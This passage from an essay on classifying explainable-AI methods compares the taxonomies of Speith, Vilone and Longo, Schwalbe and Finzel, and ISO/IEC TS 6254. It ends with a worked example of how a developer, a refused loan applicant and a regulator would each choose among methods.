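Speith found similar disorder in eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. He chose them as representative, without a systematic search, and divided them into four approaches.

| Approach | Papers | What it sorts by | Whom Speith thinks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning-based | 1 | How a method gets information out of the model | People developing new methods |
| Result-based | 1 | What the method produces: feature importance, a surrogate or examples | People choosing a method for an application |
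| Conceptual | 5 | Several dimensions, such as local or global | People who want an overview, including those from other disciplines |
| Mixed | 4 | The standard divisions first, then a mixture of the other criteria | Newcomers |

Of the five schemes in the first table, his sample included only Barredo Arrieta and colleagues', as a mixed taxonomy. The field guide would mostly count as functioning-based. Gilpin's and Räuker's schemes don't fit any of the four approaches, because they sort methods by what the methods explain, such as a network's processing or its representations.

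Speith then compared how the papers classified well-known methods. The next table shows five of his seven examples, with placements by Angelov and colleagues, Belle and Papantonis, McDermid and colleagues, Samek and Müller, and Vilone and Longo. A dash means he found no placement.

| Method | Angelov | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid | Samek and Müller | Vilone and Longo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
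| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance (perturbation) | Surrogates | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (gradient) | Local perturbations | Visual |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation) | Leveraging structure | Visual |
| Counterfactuals | – | Local explanation | Example-based | – | – |
| Concept activation vectors | Concept model | – | – | Meta-explanation | Numerical |

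### Why the placements conflict

Some of the conflicts are only about names. "Surrogate model" and "simplification" mean the same thing here, as do "feature relevance" and "feature importance". Speith singles out "simplification" as confusing because a newcomer might think it means changing the original model.

Other labels differ because the taxonomies use different criteria. For LIME, "surrogate" correctly describes what the method builds, "feature importance" what it shows the user, and "mixed" the display. The labels for concept activation vectors describe different halves of the method. "Concept model" fits the vector, and "meta-explanation" loosely fits the concept score. A meta-explanation combines explanations of individual cases, and the score does something similar by counting the images for which more stripes would raise the zebra score. However, Speith defines meta-explanations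 as working on the results of other explanation methods.

The labels for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients seem to reflect a disagreement about how the methods work. McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT perturbation-based and integrated gradients gradient-based, while Samek and Müller put integrated gradients under perturbations and DeepLIFT under methods that exploit a model's structure. Integrated gradients fits both of its labels, since it computes gradients at many altered inputs. DeepLIFT uses only one altered input, the baseline, so "perturbation-based" fits it poorly. The better labels are "leveraging structure" for DeepLIFT and "gradient-based" for integrated gradients.

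The two methods are also more closely related than either pair of labels suggests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists them among the pairs of methods connected by known reductions. Their scores matched on one of the two small networks used to illustrate implementation invariance, but not on the other. Neither pair of labels helps predict when the scores will agree.

Some conflicts are plainly factual. *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) lists layer-wise relevance propagation as model-agnostic, while *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) correctly lists it as model-specific. The papers also differ on influence functions, which Vilone and Longo describe as measuring the contribution of input features and Schwalbe and Finzel describe as measuring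 the influence of training examples. This may not be a true contradiction, since the name comes from classical statistics and Vilone and Longo may have had another technique in mind.

The surveys also disagree about which models are transparent. Schwalbe and Finzel list support vector machines as inherently transparent, provided the kernel is not too complex, while *XAIR* (2023) lists them as black boxes. Both can be right about particular cases, since a linear machine with four features is easy to interpret but one with a curved boundary in 40 dimensions is not.

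A shared glossary would resolve the conflicts over names, and classifying methods along separate dimensions would resolve the conflicts over criteria. To correct errors of fact, someone has to check each method against its original paper.

### Speith's combined taxonomy

Speith proposes keeping the standard divisions and adding separate dimensions for functioning, result and output format. A method can have more than one value in a dimension. In this scheme, LIME is post-hoc, model-agnostic and local, works by perturbation, and produces both a surrogate and feature relevance.

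The scheme works less well for counterfactuals and concept activation vectors. Speith puts both under feature relevance, and suggests subcategories to distinguish features already in the data from concepts a user defined. But a counterfactual doesn't score features, and it may leave one unchanged even though that feature matters a great deal to the model. Counterfactuals would fit better in his category of examples, since each one is an altered case.

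Sparse autoencoders are harder to classify. They exploit a model's structure, so they fit under functioning, but their result is a set of directions inside the network, which is not a surrogate for the model, a relevance score or an example. Chain of thought has a clear output format, text, but doesn't clearly fit any result category either. Speith intended his taxonomy to be extendable, and adding a dimension for the object of explanation would solve most of these problems. Gilpin and colleagues had already supplied suitable values for that dimension in 2018.

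He also considers adding fidelity as a dimension, reasoning that model-specific methods are more faithful because they use the model's internals. But guided backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, which suggests that access to internals doesn't guarantee fidelity. Fidelity also varies with the model and the input, so a fixed label for each method could be misleading.

### A database and a decision tree

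A taxonomy has little practical use until someone classifies methods with it, so Speith also proposes a searchable database. A psychologist could search for methods by the kind of result they produce, and an engineer by the models the methods work on.

Sokol and Flach had already proposed "fact sheets" that describe a method by more than 30 attributes. The sheets add finer levels to familiar divisions. For example, they place methods that work on one class of models between model-agnostic and model-specific methods. Speith acknowledges that Sokol and Flach meant this as a list of attributes rather than a taxonomy, and it is a good way to record a single method. But so much detail makes it hard to group methods. Thirty yes-or-no attributes allow more than a billion combinations, so almost every method would be in a class of its own. Filling in 30 attributes for 100 methods would also create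 3,000 entries to check.

Many methods have few earlier classifications to check against. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* found that about 82% of the algorithms in its 30 surveys appeared in fewer than five of them, and only about 9% appeared in ten or more. The disputes over LIME and integrated gradients are visible because many people have classified these methods, but errors about obscure methods are probably much harder to spot.

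Speith's remaining proposal is a decision tree, like the one by Arya and colleagues. Its first question might be whether the system already exists, since only a new system can be explainable by design. Arya and colleagues wanted a genuine taxonomy, so each question appears only once in their tree. Speith would let questions recur, so that people with different purposes could arrive at the same method. He also suggests separate trees for researchers from outside computer science and for areas where lives are at stake, since some methods would be unsuitable in those areas.

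This is the most promising of the three proposals for someone who has to choose a method. The user doesn't need to know what "structure leveraging" means. But they can only find a suitable method through the tree if someone has classified it correctly in the database.

### Output formats

Vilone and Longo reviewed more than 200 papers and sorted methods first by output format (numerical, rules, textual, visual or mixed) and then by type of model. They also recorded each method's stage, scope, problem type and input data.

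Vilone and Longo overstate the novelty of format when they present it as a dimension that no published classification had considered. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues already had categories for text and visual explanations. But Vilone and Longo applied the idea much more systematically and kept format separate from scope.

Explanation format is a poor way to find comparable methods. SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME all give each feature a score, but Vilone and Longo classify SHAP as numerical, integrated gradients as visual and LIME as mixed. A bank could show any of the three as a list of numbers or a bar chart. Vilone and Longo also separate counterfactual methods. Feature tweaking, which looks for changes to a case that would make a random forest classify it differently, is numerical, while DiCE is mixed because its format depends on the input data.

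Schwalbe and Finzel separate the type of information in an explanation from its presentation. A counterfactual is a type of information, and a developer can present it as text or a picture. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) mixes the two. Its five forms of explanation are numerical, textual, visual, examples and counterfactuals, so the sentence "You would have got the loan on £45,000" is both textual and counterfactual.

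Format still matters once someone has chosen a method. Speith points out that text takes time to read, which makes it less suitable for urgent decisions. Vilone and Longo say that many people find numbers dull and hard to understand. A developer can often change the format of an explanation without changing the method.

### Merging the existing surveys

Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed more than 50 surveys and combined their terms into one taxonomy. Its three main parts follow the order in which someone would build an explanation system:

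- **Problem definition** covers the task, the type of data and how interpretable the model already is.
- **The explanator**, meaning the component that produces explanations, covers the inputs it needs, what it returns, whether users can interact with it and any mathematical constraints.
- **Metrics** covers evaluation, using Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels.

The most useful addition is the "object of explanation", which has five values: processing, inner representation, development during training, uncertainty and data. Inner representation is divided into units, vectors and layers, as in Gilpin and colleagues' scheme. Concept activation vectors go under vectors and influence functions under development during training, so the two methods that were hardest to place in the general schemes both fit sensibly here. Sparse autoencoders came later but would also fit under vectors. Schwalbe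 and Finzel call LIME a "corner case" because it both scores features and approximates the model's decision boundary, which is a fair explanation of its many labels.

The merger has some weak points. It defines post-hoc methods as ones that derive an explanation from a "helper model", but integrated gradients has no helper model. It also describes human-grounded tests as requiring subjective judgement, although when people predict a model's output in such a test, they are either right or wrong. Its category of self-explaining models treats the explanation as an additional output, but a model's answer can depend on its chain of thought.

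Schwalbe and Finzel call their taxonomy complete with respect to the existing literature. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) puts "complete" in quotation marks, which seems right for a taxonomy from 2021. Merging surveys can fill one survey's gaps with categories from another, but it can't add a category missing from all of them.

*XAIR*, which draws on 227 reviews, organises the same material by five steps of software development: requirements, design, implementation, evaluation and deployment. This should help a team decide when to think about explanations, though it isn't enough to choose a method.

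Zhong distinguishes what an analyst can inspect from what a recipient can understand, and defines five capacities: the interpretability of data, of a model and of an explanation, the explainability of a result, and post-hoc interpretability. It follows that a model that is explainable by design still needs someone to communicate its results. This corrects the claim by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues that such models need no further analysis. But the five capacities hardly separate methods. Of the eight methods in the first table, all but chain of thought provide post-hoc interpretability.

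### An international standard

In September 2025, the standards bodies ISO and IEC published the technical specification TS 6254 to describe approaches to explainability and help people match them to their objectives (ISO/IEC, 2025). Its taxonomy has four parts.

| Part | Categories |
|---|---|
| Explanation needs | Audience's expertise, activity, scope, completeness, depth, reasoning path, implicit or explicit |
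| Form | Numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based, interactive tools |
| Technical approach | Empirical analysis, post-hoc interpretation, inherently interpretable components, architecture- and task-driven explainability |
| Technical constraints | How general the method is, what access it needs, what display it needs |

ISO/IEC also list ten groups of stakeholders, including developers, auditors, authorities and the "AI subject", such as a loan applicant. The specification therefore covers needs and methods in one scheme, unlike most of the academic taxonomies. Its unusual category of empirical analysis includes ablation (removing part of a system to see what changes) and error analysis, which most taxonomies treat as ordinary testing.

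The specification distinguishes "rationale-based processing" from "rationale generation as auxiliary output". Judging by the names, this seems to be the same distinction as between chain of thought and self-explanation. None of the five schemes in the first table includes it. However, the specification has no main category for a network's units, layers or directions.

The March 2025 draft from ISO/IEC also distinguishes two meanings of "black box". A closed box is a system from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs, while an opaque box is one that people can't understand from its structure. IBM's two-rule credit model would be closed if the bank kept the rules secret, but it wouldn't be opaque. A deep network with 50 million parameters is opaque even when its parameters are published.

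The draft's definition of an explanation is more worrying, because it lets an explanation express either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision. A justification only has to be sufficient for choosing the decision, whether or not it played any part. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant because of her surname, but her debts would also have been enough for a refusal. "Your debts are too high" is then a justification, so it counts as an explanation. The distinction is useful, but a bank that provides an explanation should have to say which kind it is.

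### Whether a taxonomy improves the choice

Almost every taxonomy paper claims to help people choose a method, but neither Speith nor Vilone and Longo tested whether theirs does. Speith's advice about which approach suits which reader is plausible, but it is his opinion. Researchers could test a taxonomy fairly simply by giving two groups of developers the same requests for explanations, providing only one group with the taxonomy, and measuring how well the intended users perform with the methods each group picks. Such a study may exist, but it is not easy to find.

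People use taxonomies to describe choices that others have already made. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) adopted the scheme by Ali and colleagues because it was up to date. It put 51 papers under post-hoc methods, 23 under explaining the model and 20 under explaining the data. More than half of the entries are in one category, so most of the distinctions between methods have to come from the subcategories.

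There is some evidence that knowing the category isn't enough to choose a method. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for tree models, on a real fraud-detection task. All three score features, so a taxonomy based on the type of result would group them together. But the fraud analysts liked LIME least, possibly because its explanations varied too little from case to case. Only three analysts took part, so the result is weak evidence about LIME in general. A developer could still use the same approach to choose among the remaining candidates, by testing them with the people who will use them.

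### Three people choose from the table

Suppose a bank uses a boosted tree ensemble to assess loan applications. Of the eight methods, only permutation importance, LIME and counterfactuals can be used. Integrated gradients and influence functions need gradients, concept activation vectors and sparse autoencoders need layers of activations, and chain of thought needs a model that generates text.

The **developer** suspects that the model relies too heavily on the code of the branch that handled the application. This is a question about the whole model, so she needs permutation importance. If accuracy hardly changes when she shuffles the codes, she should still check whether another feature, such as the applicant's postal code, contains the same information. LIME could then help her examine individual refusals that seem odd.

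The **refused applicant** who wants to be approved next time needs a counterfactual that alters only things she can change. If she wants to contest the decision instead, LIME could suggest which entries counted against her, though the bank would have to keep a record of the explanation. Neither method would show her how the bank treated similar applicants.

The **regulator** wants to know whether the bank treats ethnic groups differently. Permutation importance could easily mislead him, even though it is a global method. If ethnicity isn't an input, there is no column to shuffle, and the model could still discriminate through postal codes. A high score for postal codes wouldn't show whom they harm. He would do better to start by comparing refusal rates and errors across groups. That comparison fits ISO/IEC's category of empirical analysis, though it isn't an explanation method in any of the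 five schemes. Counterfactuals for a large sample of applicants could then show whether one group typically needs a higher income to be approved.

People narrowed their choice of method almost entirely by the type of model, the scope of the question and their goal. Guidotti's and Barredo Arrieta's schemes help with the type of model because they record which models a method works on. Classifying LIME as distillation or simplification did not affect anyone's choice.

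If the bank replaced the ensemble with a deep network, the developer would gain the most. She could use influence functions to look for mislabelled training records that contributed to a bad decision. She could also collect applications from seasonal workers and test whether the network has a direction for seasonal work that affects its output. Gilpin's division would become useful to her, because explaining why the network refused one applicant and finding out what it has learned about seasonal work require different methods. The applicant would still need a counterfactual, and the regulator would still start by comparing outcomes.

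If an assistant writes out its reasoning before it decides, all three of them could read that reasoning. In ISO/IEC's terms, the regulator should treat the text as a justification at most until someone has changed the reasoning and checked whether the decision changes too.
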